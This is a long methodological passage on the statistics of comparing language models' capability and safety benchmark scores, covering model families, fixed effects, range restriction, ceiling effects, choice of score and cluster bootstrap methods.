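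Stewart and colleagues compared OpenAI and Anthropic models with the same estimated overall tendency to refuse HarmBench requests, and still found a difference between the companies on 13 of 398 requests. Only one difference remained after they matched the models separately on direct requests, requests embedded in longer scenarios, and requests for copyrighted text. So the companies' models may differ mainly in which kinds of request they refuse. The separate matching could also have hidden real differences, because it estimates each model's tendency to refuse from the same requests it then tests for differences.

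There is much more data on ordinary exam questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models that both get a multiple-choice question wrong choose the same wrong answer. Pairs drawn from 71 models on the HELM leaderboard agreed 60% of the time, against 33% for random guessing. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. In the Hugging Face data, sharing a developer raised agreement by 6.6 percentage points, and sharing a base architecture by 7.6.

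Accuracy also mattered in the HELM data. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on about 13 points more of their shared errors than two average models did, while sharing a developer added only 2 points. So capable models from different companies are not fully independent either, and an effective sample size that adjusts only for model families may be too high. But agreement on wrong answers can't be treated as an ICC, because if every model makes the same mistake, all their scores fall by the same amount and no correlation changes.

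Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, measured a different kind of overlap, the errors that models share because of a test's choice of questions. For 12 groups of sibling models on a public leaderboard, they estimated how closely the siblings' scores would move together if the test contained other questions of the same kind. The average correlation within a group ranged from 0.66 to 0.86, with a median of 0.71, compared with 0.50 between models from different providers.

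The 0.50 mostly reflects questions that are hard or easy for every model, which raise or lower all the scores together. After removing that common part, siblings share about (0.71 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50), or 42%, of the remaining error. Testing more siblings therefore averages out this error more slowly than testing unrelated models would. The error is already small on long tests and broad panels, so the overlap matters mainly when a panel contains models of similar ability.

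These correlations also depend on how the analyst computes them. For five fine-tuned versions of one small Qwen model, Yang and Chen got a correlation of 0.90 when they pooled all the questions and 0.46 when they used the leaderboard's own score, which gives small tests as much weight as large ones. When they resampled whole MMLU subjects instead of single questions, the second correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.92. An analyst therefore cannot take a sibling correlation from one leaderboard and use it as the ICC of another panel.

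### Deciding which models are related

Grouping models into families by developer is convenient, but it can miss connections between models from different companies. In Kim and colleagues' data, a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Neither company had announced a link between the models.

In *PhyloLM*, Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024) tried to infer how models are related from their output. They gave 111 open and 45 closed models the same unfinished texts, sampled the next few characters many times, and measured how often two models continued a text in the same way. They then used a method from genetics to build a family tree from these similarities, which largely matched the known relationships. They also used the similarities to predict benchmark scores, and tested the predictions on families they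 had left out entirely, because scores within a family can be highly correlated.

The definition of a family also changes the count. Each of the 26 chat models has its own base model, so grouping by base model would produce 26 single-model families and treat the eight Qwen models as unrelated. Separating Llama 2 from Llama 3 lowers m only from 4.6 to 4.2.

Economists face the same choice when deciding whether to group pupils by classroom or by school. MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022), in *Cluster-Robust Inference*, explain that grouping too narrowly produces too many false positives, while grouping too broadly makes real effects harder to detect and can also produce false positives when there are few groups. One cautious rule they describe is to try each reasonable grouping and keep the one with the largest standard error.

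### Different relations within and between families

Counting families helps with precision, but a pooled correlation can also mix two different relations. Three invented developers, with three models each, show how.

| Developer | Capability of its models | Safety of the same models | Average capability | Average safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1, 3, 5 | 50, 40, 30 | 3 | 40 |
| Y | 2, 4, 6 | 65, 55, 45 | 4 | 55 |
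| Z | 3, 5, 7 | 80, 70, 60 | 5 | 70 |

Within every developer, the more capable models are less safe, and the correlation is −1. Between developers, the averages rise together, and the correlation is +1. The Pearson correlation across all nine models is −0.12, which an analyst would probably report as no relation. The pooled correlation combines the two parts as follows:

pooled = √(B₁B₂) × between-family correlation + √((1 − B₁)(1 − B₂)) × within-family correlation.

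B₁ is the share of the panel's variance in capability that lies between families, and B₂ is the same share for safety. In the example they are 0.20 and 0.69, so the pooled correlation is 0.37 × 1 + 0.50 × (−1), or −0.12 after rounding.

In the panel of Ren and colleagues, 37% of the variance in capability lies between developers. If 60% of the variance in a safety score did too, the overall correlation would weight the between-developer correlation by 0.47 and the within-developer correlation by 0.50, or almost equally. Ren and colleagues report only the overall correlation.

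Wang and colleagues do report correlations within developers, for the six that have at least four models on their expanded panel.

| Developer | Models | Capability and misalignment safety | Capability and jailbreak safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 4 | −1.00 | −0.40 |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 5 | −0.90 | 0.80 |
| Google | 4 | −0.60 | −0.40 |
| Meta | 4 | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| OpenAI | 8 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
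| Anthropic | 5 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Average, weighted by number of models | | −0.14 | 0.26 |

Mistral's correlation of −1.00 is not significant at the 5% level, and no correlation from four models can be. A test can rank four models in only 24 orders. One matches the capability ranking and one reverses it, so chance alone gives a perfect correlation, positive or negative, with probability 2/24, or 0.083. The p-value for Qwen's −0.90 is also 0.083, because 10 of the 120 possible orders of five models give a correlation at least that strong. None of the 12 correlations is significant by itself.

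The misalignment correlations are harder to dismiss together than individually. If capability and safety are unrelated within a developer, the squared correlation times (n − 1) averages 1, so the total for six developers should be about 6. The misalignment total is 12.3, and a total that high would occur by chance roughly 1% of the time. The jailbreak total is 8.7, which has a probability of about 14%. This rough test ignores ties and treats each developer's models as independent. It suggests that the relation between capability and misalignment differs between developers, but it cannot show which individual correlations are right.

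The weighted averages are close to the pooled correlations of −0.16 and 0.34, so mixing developers does not explain the pooled correlations on this panel. But the average of −0.14 describes every individual developer poorly, since the closest of the six values is −0.40. Some developers' models also cover a narrow range of capability, where measurement error affects the ranking more.

### Developer policy, release date and safety training

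Models of similar capability can differ greatly in safety. On the expanded panel, o3-mini, Grok-4.3 and DeepSeek-V3 have nearly the same exam average, but their misalignment safety scores are 0.99, 0.70 and 0.19, plausibly because their developers made different decisions about safety training. Wang and colleagues caution that none of the comparisons they make between developers is causal, partly because the exams may miss differences in agentic ability.

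Developer policy can also create a correlation when capability has no effect on safety. A large company can afford both a more capable model and a bigger safety team. Suppose that safety effort correlates at 0.6 with capability and at 0.7 with safety scores, and that nothing else connects capability to safety scores. Capability and safety scores will then correlate at 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, just above the level that Ren and colleagues treat as low. Testing more models would make the estimate of this correlation more precise but would not remove the effect of safety effort.

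*Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (2025) found a pattern that would fit this explanation. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Amazon and Google scored highest on safety, which the study links to the companies' priorities, their histories and the scale at which they deploy models. The average scores of the best and worst models were 34 points apart, but each model had only ten evaluations, and no model differed significantly from the others after a correction for multiple comparisons. The study also did not measure how much safety work each company did, so its account of the causes is a guess.

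Release date causes a similar problem, because newer models tend to be more capable and have also had newer safety methods. An analyst could adjust for the date, as Zhu does, but this would also remove real progress in capability. Safety effort is even harder to adjust for, because developers rarely publish figures for it, and adjusting for a rough proxy would remove only part of its influence.

### What family fixed effects can remove

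Family fixed effects give each family its own baseline. The analyst subtracts the family's average from each model's capability and safety scores, then correlates the differences. In the example above, the three models from each developer become −2, 0 and 2 on capability and 10, 0 and −10 on safety. The correlation across all the models is then −1, the same as within each developer.

Fixed effects remove everything that is the same for all of a family's models, whether or not anyone has measured it. This includes a company's general attitude to safety, its usual data sources and the average strictness of its refusal training. Fixed effects therefore control well for differences in developer policy, as long as the policy stays constant.

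Many relevant causes change within a family. Llama 3 came after Llama 2, so comparing Meta's models still mixes capability with release date and any change in Meta's safety training. A company may also test its largest model more thoroughly than its smallest. Grouping by version instead of developer would account for some of the changes over time, but it would leave fewer models in each group and would not help if safety effort depends on model size.

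Fixed effects do not make sibling models independent either. MacKinnon and colleagues show that fixed effects remove all the dependence within a group only if the shared influence affects every member equally. In their example, a teacher helps some pupils more than others, so subtracting the class average removes only the teacher's average effect. Similarly, a safety recipe might work better on large models than on small ones. The analyst would still need standard errors that allow for related models, such as those from resampling whole families.

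Fixed effects can also make the slope estimate less precise. A developer with a single model, such as Databricks, no longer contributes to the estimate. In the 26-model panel, the method discards the 37% of the variance in capability that lies between developers. That loss alone makes the standard error of the slope about 26% larger, although removing large safety differences between developers can offset it. Noise in the capability score also does more damage, because less real variation remains. Fixed effects cannot estimate the influence of anything that never varies within a family, such as whether the developer has a public safety policy.

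The choice between a pooled and a within-family correlation depends on the question. A company comparing models from several suppliers can use a pooled correlation to see whether more capable models are usually safer, whatever the reason, including differences between developers. A developer planning a larger version of an existing model needs the correlation within that model's family, because the developer's data and policies will mostly stay the same.

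The worry about safetywashing is closer to the developer's question, because it concerns what happens when one company trains a bigger model. The most direct evidence would come from models that differ in size but share a training recipe, like Alibaba's eight Qwen models in the panel of Ren and colleagues. Those eight account for 54% of the panel's within-developer variation in capability. A within-developer correlation from the panel would therefore describe Alibaba's models more than any other developer's, and the panel has too few models from the other developers to show whether the same relation holds there.

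## Curved relations, ceilings and the choice of score

Pearson and Spearman correlations both describe a relation with one number and one sign. That works only if safety keeps moving in the same direction as capability rises. Suppose seven models have capability scores x of −3, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 and 3, and

safety = −x².

Safety rises from −9 for the weakest model to 0 for the middle one, then falls back to −9 for the strongest. Capability determines safety exactly, yet the Pearson and Spearman correlations are both zero because the fall cancels the rise. The Spearman correlation is 1 among the four weakest models and −1 among the four strongest.

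A relation can also curve without changing direction. For example, the same seven models could follow the saturating curve y = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which flattens near 0 and 1.

| Capability | Safety on the curve | Straight-line prediction | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.05 | 0.00 | +0.05 |
| −2 | 0.12 | 0.16 | −0.05 |
| −1 | 0.27 | 0.33 | −0.06 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.67 | +0.06 |
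| 2 | 0.88 | 0.84 | +0.05 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 1.00 | −0.05 |

Here Spearman is 1 and Pearson is 0.99, so neither correlation shows that a straight line is the wrong fit. But in the residualized safety scores, the model at x = 1 looks 11 percentage points safer for its ability than the model at x = 3, though both lie exactly on the curve.

If a second safety test follows the same curve, the two tests will have identical residuals and a partial correlation of 1, even though they share nothing but capability. Schuster, Rijnhart and colleagues (2023) class this as residual confounding and warn that an adjustment with the wrong shape can even add bias (*Misspecification of confounder-exposure and confounder-outcome associations leads to bias in effect estimates*). Adjusting on ranks, as Wang and colleagues do, solves the problem for the saturating curve but not for the first example, where two tests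 that both follow −x² would still have a partial correlation of 1.

The underlying relation between safety and capability sometimes changes direction. *SafeRBench* (2025), which tests models that reason before answering, found that safety first improved with size and then declined as larger models became overly helpful. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, collects published trends for seven kinds of risk and finds conflicting results for most of them. Most of those comparisons cover only two to five model sizes, and at least three are needed to detect a change of direction.

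Canale also measured how much training compute it took to correct risky stated dispositions in Qwen2.5 models. Over the whole range, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, the compute grew as size to the power 0.48, so a model ten times larger needed about three times as much. Among the largest models the exponent was closer to 1, so a model ten times larger would need nearly ten times as much. The exponent for the whole range would therefore be a poor guide to still larger models.

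### Which part of the range the panel covers

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* models a benchmark score as the saturating curve above, where x is the model's capability minus the benchmark's difficulty, multiplied by a slope. Raising x from 0 to 1 adds 23 points to the score, but raising it from 2 to 3 adds only 7. A panel of strong models on an easy test will therefore show a weaker relation than a panel of mid-level models.

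This may partly explain the results on TruthfulQA, which adamk and colleagues thought had tracked scale less closely among weaker models. They expect sycophancy to follow the same pattern. Canale's table includes an early result in which the largest pretrained models were the least truthful, whereas Ren and colleagues found a correlation of +0.70 across 27 base models. The two studies used different models, so their results don't establish a single curve.

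A narrow panel can weaken a correlation even if the relation is perfectly straight. Psychologists call this range restriction. *Meta-Analysis of the Validity of General Mental Ability for Five Performance Criteria* defines it as a smaller standard deviation in the sample than in the population. If u is the ratio of the two standard deviations, a correlation r becomes

restricted correlation = r × u / √(1 − r² + r²u²).

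The capability scores of Ren and colleagues' 26 chat models have a standard deviation of 2.97, compared with 1.38 for the stronger 13 and 2.13 for the weaker 13. Because a narrower range of scores lowers the correlation, a correlation of 0.80 across the panel would fall to about 0.53 in the stronger half and 0.69 in the weaker half, even if safety depended on capability in the same way throughout. A lower correlation among the best models is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the relation has weakened. This range restriction could not explain a lower correlation in the weaker half than in the stronger half, because the weaker half's scores are more spread out.

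Using the formula in reverse requires the standard deviation of the unrestricted population. Personnel researchers can estimate that from job applicants, but nobody has defined the equivalent population of AI models. Slopes are better to compare than correlations. If the relation is linear and researchers select models on capability alone, a panel with a narrow range of capability has the same slope, although the estimate is less precise.

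That protection disappears when models are selected on a third variable, which *A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions* calls indirect restriction. For example, AgentHarm has no usable scores for models that fail its tool-use procedure. If tool-use ability is related to both capability and safety, leaving out those models can change the slope as well as the correlation.

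### Ceilings

A test that is too easy leaves many models with the maximum score. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) calls a benchmark saturated when the top models score near its ceiling and cannot be distinguished statistically. When Wang and colleagues ran their jailbreak test with a single template, a role-play prompt known as AIM, 11 of 22 models refused every request and so got the maximum score. After they averaged over three templates, no model was at the ceiling, and the partial correlation with AgentHarm rose from 0.50 to 0.72.

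Ties explain only part of that increase. If a relation is equally strong across the whole range, tying the top half of 22 models lowers a Spearman correlation by about 6%, which would turn 0.72 into 0.67. The AIM prompt also seems to be a poorer match for AgentHarm. Taken individually, the templates in the three-template set give partial correlations of 0.44 for AIM and 0.62 and 0.70 for the other two.

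The greater danger is that a ceiling hides differences among the tied models. Safety could rise with capability and then fall among the strongest models, but if those models all get full marks on an easy test, the scores will show only the rise.

A rank correlation can also make tiny differences look important, because a step from 98 to 99 counts as much as one from 40 to 90. Ren and colleagues report a correlation of 0.467 with capability for MoralChoice, although most models score around 100% on it. After a reader questioned the paper's use of slopes, one of the post's authors agreed that the variance of scores across models described this problem more naturally. However high the correlation, if the models barely differ, a developer can't gain much on the benchmark by building a bigger model.

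Statistical methods such as the Tobit model can correct for ceilings. Wang and Li (2025), in *Tobit modeling for dependent-sample t-tests and moderated regression*, explain that treating maximum scores as exact underestimates both the mean and the variance. A Tobit model instead treats a maximum score as a lower bound and assumes a distribution, usually normal, for the hidden values. With half the panel at the ceiling, the estimates would depend heavily on that assumption. *Analysis of change in patient-reported outcome measures with floor and ceiling effects* recommends choosing an instrument without a ceiling in the first place, which is in effect what Wang and colleagues did by adding templates.

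### Different scores from the same answers

Of the 571 records in R-Judge, 301 are unsafe and 270 are harmless. Specificity covers only the harmless ones, and recall is the share of the unsafe ones that a model calls unsafe. Balanced accuracy averages the two. The benchmark's official score is

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses),

where a hit is an unsafe record that the model calls unsafe.

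Wang and colleagues computed all four from the same runs. The first two columns of correlations below cover 20 models, and the last covers 18.

| R-Judge score | Correlation with MMLU | Correlation with GPQA | Correlation with misalignment safety, adjusted for capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.41 |
| Recall | 0.40 | 0.32 | −0.46 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.19 |
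| F1 | 0.76 | 0.62 | −0.29 |

It may seem odd that balanced accuracy correlates with MMLU more strongly than either of its two parts. The reason is that specificity and recall each depend on how well a model tells records apart and on how readily it calls anything unsafe. A suspicious model gains recall and loses specificity. In the published scores for 18 models, the two correlate at about −0.7. Averaging them largely cancels the suspicion and leaves the ability to discriminate, which tracks MMLU. For two parts with equal spread, the expected correlation is

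(0.16 + 0.40) / √(2 × (1 − 0.7)) = 0.72,

close to the 0.71 that Wang and colleagues found.

F1 also counts both kinds of mistake, but it gives no direct credit for clearing a harmless record. A program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models with valid output. Llama-3.1-8B nearly does this, with a specificity of 0.04, and its F1 works out at about 0.70. o3-mini has almost the same F1, although it clears 97% of the harmless records and misses nearly half of the unsafe ones.

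In the last column, even the sign of the correlation depends on which score is used. None of those four correlations is significant, so a researcher who reported only one could suggest a positive or a negative relation on very little evidence.

The choice of score also matters for calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy. On the same MMLU answers, Ren and colleagues found a correlation with accuracy of 0.955 using the Brier score and 0.201 using calibration error. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probabilities and what turned out to be correct. It equals the squared calibration error plus the average of p(1 − p), where p is the model's accuracy at a given level of confidence. A model that is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, and so is one for which both figures are 90%. But the second term is 0.24 for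 the first model and 0.09 for the second, so the Brier score favours the more accurate one.

In the version of TruthfulQA with written answers, scores depend on how the judge treats refusals, and "I have no comment" counts as truthful. For chat models, capability correlates at 0.328 with truthfulness alone and at 0.729 with truthfulness combined with informativeness. For base models, the correlations are 0.747 with truthfulness alone and 0.496 with the combined score. Capability is therefore more closely correlated with the combined score in chat models than in base models, but less closely with truthfulness alone.

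The clearest example of a correlation changing sign with the choice of score comes from forecasting. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, asked 28 models to predict quantities such as population and treasury in simulated strategy games. For quantities prone to collapse, more capable models did worse at the longest horizon under one scoring rule (ρ = −0.50), but better when the same forecasts were scored under another (ρ = +0.50). Both correlations are significant.

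The favourable rule was the Brier score, which here evaluates the forecast probability of passing a single threshold. The other rule, CRPS, adds up the Brier score over every possible threshold. Suppose the threshold is 50 and the true value is 100. Two forecasts with high-end estimates of 300 and 10,000 can give the same probability of passing 50, and so get the same Brier score, but CRPS penalises the second heavily. The more capable models made this kind of error more often because they extrapolated growth that later collapsed.

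### Fitting a curve to two dozen models

For scores that run from 0 to 100%, the simplest remedy for flattening is the logit transformation, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the score as a proportion. It straightens the saturating curve from the first example and reduces every residual to zero. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* applies it to leaderboard scores before fitting a linear model. The transformation doesn't change Spearman correlations, because it preserves the order of the models.

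The logit transformation magnifies noise near 0% and 100%. On a test of 100 questions, the standard error of the logit is 0.2 for a model that scores 50% and 0.7 for one that scores 98%. A perfect score has no finite logit, so analysts usually add half a success and half a failure to the counts. The logit of a perfect score then depends on the length of the test, and is 4.6 for 50 refusals out of 50 but 5.3 for 100 out of 100.

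Whether to stretch the scale also depends on how the score will be used. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) observes that models can converge in raw accuracy while differing by orders of magnitude in error rate. Cutting successful attacks from 1% to 0.1% adds less than one point to a safety score, but it matters a great deal to a company that handles millions of requests.

Fitting an S-curve directly takes no more parameters than fitting a straight line. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) does this for 38 models. But the data rarely show which S-curve is right. In *EdgeBench* (2026), which studies how agents improve with experience, several S-curves fit almost equally well, so the choice was based on a theory of how agents learn.

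More flexible methods estimate the shape of the relation from the data. Monotone regression fits the best-fitting step function that never decreases. A spline joins curves at chosen points called knots, and a restricted cubic spline is straight beyond the outermost knots. But flexible methods also fit noise. If safety and capability are unrelated, a fit with k parameters besides the intercept will still explain about k/(n − 1) of the variance in safety across n independent models.

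| Method | Parameters besides the intercept | Variance explained by chance, 26 models |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 1 | 4% |
| Quadratic curve | 2 | 8% |
| Restricted cubic spline, 3 knots | 2 | 8% |
| Monotone regression | 2.9 on average | 11% |
| Separate lines for the weaker and stronger halves | 3 | 12% |
| Restricted cubic spline, 5 knots | 4 | 16% |
| Tenth-degree polynomial | 10 | 40% |

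Overfitting distorts residuals most at the ends of the capability range. The weakest chat model in Ren and colleagues' panel, Qwen1.5 0.5B, has a capability score of −7.56, and the next weakest has −4.54. If Qwen's safety score rose by 10 points, a straight line fitted to the panel would rise by 2.9 points at Qwen's capability score, and a quadratic curve would rise by 7.1. Qwen's residual from the quadratic would grow by only 2.9 points, so the curve would absorb most of anything unusual about its safety score. A restricted cubic spline with three knots, placed at the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of capability, would rise by about 5.4 points at the same place.

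*Modeling non-linear relationships in epidemiological data* favors splines over polynomials, partly because polynomials can bend implausibly at the edges of the data. Three knots are a sensible limit for a spline fitted to two dozen models. Monotone regression needs no knots, but it assumes the direction of the relationship in advance, so an increasing fit would treat a real decline among the strongest models as noise.

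Separate correlations for the weaker and stronger halves are easy to explain and would show the reversal in the −x² example. But with 13 independent models in each half, the two correlations would have to be about 0.43 and −0.43 for their difference to be significant. Choosing the dividing point after looking at the data makes a chance difference more likely.

### Checks on a scatter plot

With capability on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical, a reader can spot many of these problems without any software:

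- Cover the right half of the plot, then the left. If the points slope in opposite directions, one correlation cannot describe them.
- Look for points lined up along the top or bottom edge, and check how many points of safety score separate the rest.
- Cover any isolated point at either end and see whether the trend survives.
- Compare the points with the fitted line. If they lie mostly below it in one stretch and above it in the next, the relation is probably curved.
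- Look at which developer made each model, since the trend can differ in sign between families.

Schuster and colleagues also suggest two numerical checks. The first divides the models into equal groups by capability and looks at whether average safety changes by similar steps. The second adds a squared term to the regression and tests whether it differs from zero. The squared term detects the −x² curve, but it is exactly zero for the seven models on the saturating curve because the bends at the two ends cancel. Even for a simple hump, a test on 26 independent models has an 80% chance of detecting the curve only if the squared term explains at least about 30% of the variance that the straight line leaves unexplained.

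## Bootstrap and permutation methods for small panels

A scatter plot can show which models strongly affect a correlation, but not how much the correlation would change with other questions or other models. Bonett and Wright's formula gives an interval only for a simple correlation across independent models. In a bootstrap, the analyst treats the existing data as a stand-in for the population, draws new datasets from it, and recalculates the result on each one. This works for almost any statistic and can account for related models.

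### What to redraw

The steps are the same whatever the analyst redraws:

1. Draw as many units as the data contain, with replacement, so that some units appear several times and others not at all.
2. Recalculate everything on the new dataset, including ranks and any adjustment for capability.
3. Repeat several thousand times.
4. Sort the results and discard the lowest and highest 2.5%. The remaining range is the 95% percentile interval.

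The units can be test questions, models or whole families.

| Unit | How to redraw it | What stays fixed | Uncertainty that the interval captures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Redraw a test's questions and rescore every model on the same draw | The models | Which questions happened to be on the test |
| Models | Redraw models, each with all its scores | The questions | Which models happened to be in the panel, if they are independent |
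| Families | Redraw families, taking every model in each | The questions and the make-up of each family | Which families happened to be in the panel |

Bootstrapping over questions doesn't measure the uncertainty that comes from the choice of models, because every resample contains the same models. With unlimited questions, the interval would shrink to a single point, the exact correlation for this panel, even though another panel could give a very different correlation.

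In *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate*, Li, Liu and Yuen (2026) give two 95% intervals for one correlation. For each of 14 models, they measured how often a correct majority answer turned into a wrong one when three copies of the model debated multiple-choice questions, and how often the model changed its answer when challenged before the debate. The two rates correlate at 0.86. When they added random measurement error to the rates but kept the same models, the interval was 0.78 to 0.89. When they instead resampled the seven model families, it was 0.42 to 0.92, more than four times as wide.

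Test questions can be related too. The jailbreak test that Wang and colleagues used puts each harmful request into three templates, so they resampled requests with all three versions kept together. The resampled tests ranked the models almost as the original did, with an average correlation of 0.98. For AgentHarm, which has only 44 tasks, the average was 0.97. The choice of questions therefore adds little uncertainty to the partial correlation of 0.72 between the two tests.

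### The AgentHarm–jailbreak correlation

That partial correlation covers 19 models from eight developers. OpenAI made six of them, Meta and Mistral three each, Amazon and Alibaba's Qwen team two each, and Anthropic, DeepSeek and Google one each. Wang and colleagues report a p-value of 0.0005 and a 95% interval of 0.17 to 0.97.

The p-value comes from a permutation test, which estimates how often chance alone would produce a correlation this strong. After capability is removed from both rankings, the procedure shuffles the jailbreak residuals among the models 99,999 times and recalculates the correlation each time. If the two tests had nothing in common beyond capability, and the models were interchangeable, every assignment of residuals to models would be equally likely. Only about 50 of the shuffles gave a correlation, positive or negative, at least as strong as the observed one.

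The interval, which comes from resampling the eight developers, runs from a very weak correlation to a nearly perfect one. It can be this wide despite a p-value of 0.0005 partly because the p-value only measures evidence against a correlation of zero, not how precisely the correlation is estimated. Even if the 19 models were independent, Bonett and Wright's formula, adapted for a partial correlation, would give an interval of 0.34 to 0.90.

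The permutation test treats the 19 models as interchangeable, while the bootstrap treats the eight developers as the independent units. If models from the same developer score similarly on both benchmarks, shuffling models individually breaks up that similarity and makes strong chance correlations look rarer than they are. For example, if both benchmarks had an intraclass correlation of 0.5, the 19 models would provide about as much information as 12 independent ones, and the p-value would be roughly 0.01.

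Wang and colleagues also report a "sign-tail" of 0.018 from the developer bootstrap, a two-sided measure of how often the redrawn correlation has the opposite sign from the original. They don't treat it as a p-value, because the redraws preserve the observed relation, and a proper test must simulate data with no relation.

This was also the strongest of nine partial correlations between safety benchmarks and outside measures. A Bonferroni correction multiplies the permutation p-value by nine, giving about 0.005, so the result remains significant if the models are interchangeable. The same correction would raise the p-value of 0.018 to 0.16. The evidence for a positive relation is good, but much weaker than p = 0.0005 suggests.

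The choice between resampling models and resampling developers can determine whether a bootstrap interval includes zero. AgentHarm's partial correlation is 0.59 higher with the jailbreak test than with the blackmail and leaking scenarios. Resampling models gives an interval of 0.07 to 1.10 for this difference, while resampling developers gives 0.00 to 1.10.

### Two missing models

The partial correlation stays positive whatever AgentHarm scores Wang and colleagues assign to the two models that lack them, Command-R and Qwen-2.5-7B, but its interval can include zero. If both models had safety scores of 0.90, the correlation would fall to 0.46 and the interval, now based on nine developers, would run from −0.22 to 0.90.

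A score of 0.90 would make the two models the safest in the panel on AgentHarm, just above Llama-3.1-8B at 0.89. This is a worst case, but it could happen because AgentHarm counts a failed attempt as safe. The interval of 0.17 to 0.97 therefore applies only to models that can complete the test, and two more results could make it include zero.

### Why eight developers are few

A computer can draw eight developers with replacement in 8⁸ = 16,777,216 ordered ways. The order doesn't affect the correlation, though, so the number of distinct resamples is only

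C(15, 8) = 15! / (8! × 7!) = 6,435.

Wang and colleagues could therefore calculate the bootstrap distribution exactly instead of sampling from it, but this adds no information about developers outside the panel. Resamples contain only 5.25 different developers on average, and each developer is missing from (7/8)⁸, or 34%, of resamples.

The resamples also vary greatly in composition because some developers have more models than others. OpenAI's six models make up 32% of the real panel, but they are absent from 34% of the resamples and make up at least half the models in another 21%. The interval therefore depends heavily on the correlations in resamples where OpenAI is missing or appears several times.

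Percentile intervals also tend to be too narrow when there are few families. In the simplest case, an average over eight equally sized families, redrawing the eight values gives a variance for the average that is only 7/8 of the correct value. The interval also extends about 1.96 standard errors either way, when with eight values it should extend 2.36. These two errors make the interval more than a fifth too narrow, so it contains the true average about 89% of the time instead of 95%. Correlations are more complicated, but the same problems apply.

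A cluster jackknife provides a check. It uses the results of leaving out one family at a time, which many studies already report as a deletion test. MacKinnon and colleagues give the formula:

standard error² = ((G − 1)/G) × sum of (estimate without family g − full estimate)²,

where G is the number of families.

Wang and colleagues find that capability's correlation with misalignment safety is 1.00 lower than its correlation with retail-task success. They also publish this difference recalculated with each of the nine developers left out in turn. Applying the jackknife formula to those nine results gives a standard error of 0.24.

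| Method | 95% interval for the difference |
|---|---|
| Redrawing models | −1.48 to −0.49 |
| Redrawing nine developers | −1.49 to −0.59 |
| Jackknife over nine developers, with a t-distribution | −1.55 to −0.45 |

The developer bootstrap gives the narrowest interval, even though it is meant to account for extra uncertainty from related models. The choice of interval hardly matters here because all three are far from zero, but it could change the conclusion for a weaker result.

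### The wild cluster bootstrap

Economists often face the same problem, for example when a dataset covers thousands of people but only a few regions. In *Bootstrap-Based Improvements for Inference with Clustered Errors*, Cameron, Gelbach and Miller (2007) studied tests on data with as few as five groups. Standard tests that should give false positives 5% of the time can give them 10% of the time, and the best bootstrap methods in the paper brought the rate back to 5%.

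One improvement is to bootstrap a t-statistic (an estimate divided by its standard error) instead of the estimate itself. Some resamples are much noisier than others, and dividing each estimate by its own resample's standard error accounts for this.

Their wild cluster bootstrap also keeps every family in every resample. It tests a regression slope, so an analyst could use it to test whether AgentHarm predicts jailbreak safety after adjusting for capability:

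1. Regress the jailbreak ranks on the capability and AgentHarm ranks. Divide the AgentHarm slope by a standard error that allows for related models.
2. Regress the jailbreak ranks on the capability ranks alone, as if AgentHarm had no effect, and save each model's residual.
3. Toss a coin for each developer. On heads, keep the residuals of all its models. On tails, reverse all their signs.
4. Add these residuals to the predictions from step 2 to make artificial jailbreak scores, then repeat step 1 with them.
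5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for many sets of coin tosses. The p-value is the share of artificial t-statistics at least as large in size as the real one.

The wild cluster bootstrap generates artificial data by randomly keeping or reversing the signs of all of a developer's residuals together, which preserves the correlation among that developer's models. Each developer's models appear exactly once in every artificial dataset, whereas resampling whole developers could leave OpenAI out or include it three times. MacKinnon and colleagues recommend routinely using the version that assumes no effect when generating the data.

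However, with eight developers, the coin flips have only 2⁸ = 256 possible outcomes. Reversing all eight flips changes the sign of the t-statistic but not its size, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/256, or 0.008. The method therefore cannot produce a p-value as low as the 0.0005 from the permutation test. With five developers, the minimum is 2/32 = 0.06, so no result could be significant at the 5% level.

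The wild cluster bootstrap also has little theoretical support for panels this small. The usual proofs assume that the number of clusters, here developers, keeps growing. *Randomization Inference* (2024) identifies only one analysis for a fixed number of clusters, which requires the predictors to have similar distributions in each cluster. *Asymptotic Validity and Finite-Sample Properties of Approximate Randomization Tests* (2019) notes that this proof also requires the clusters to grow large. A panel whose developers have between one and six models meets neither condition. In simulations in *Permutation inference with a finite number of heterogeneous clusters* (2019), the wild cluster bootstrap gave too many false positives as the clusters became less alike.

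Very unequal cluster sizes cause problems even when there are many clusters. *Fast and Reliable Jackknife and Bootstrap Methods for Cluster-Robust Inference* (2023) simulated data for 50 US states, with sizes proportional to the number of companies incorporated in each, which made Delaware far larger than the rest. New versions of the wild bootstrap that use the jackknife still worked well. *Genuinely Robust Inference for Clustered Data* (2023) proves that the ordinary version can fail no matter how many clusters there are if a few extremely large ones always dominate the total. Cluster sizes in the AgentHarm panel are much less unequal than in the simulation, so the small number of developers is probably the bigger problem.

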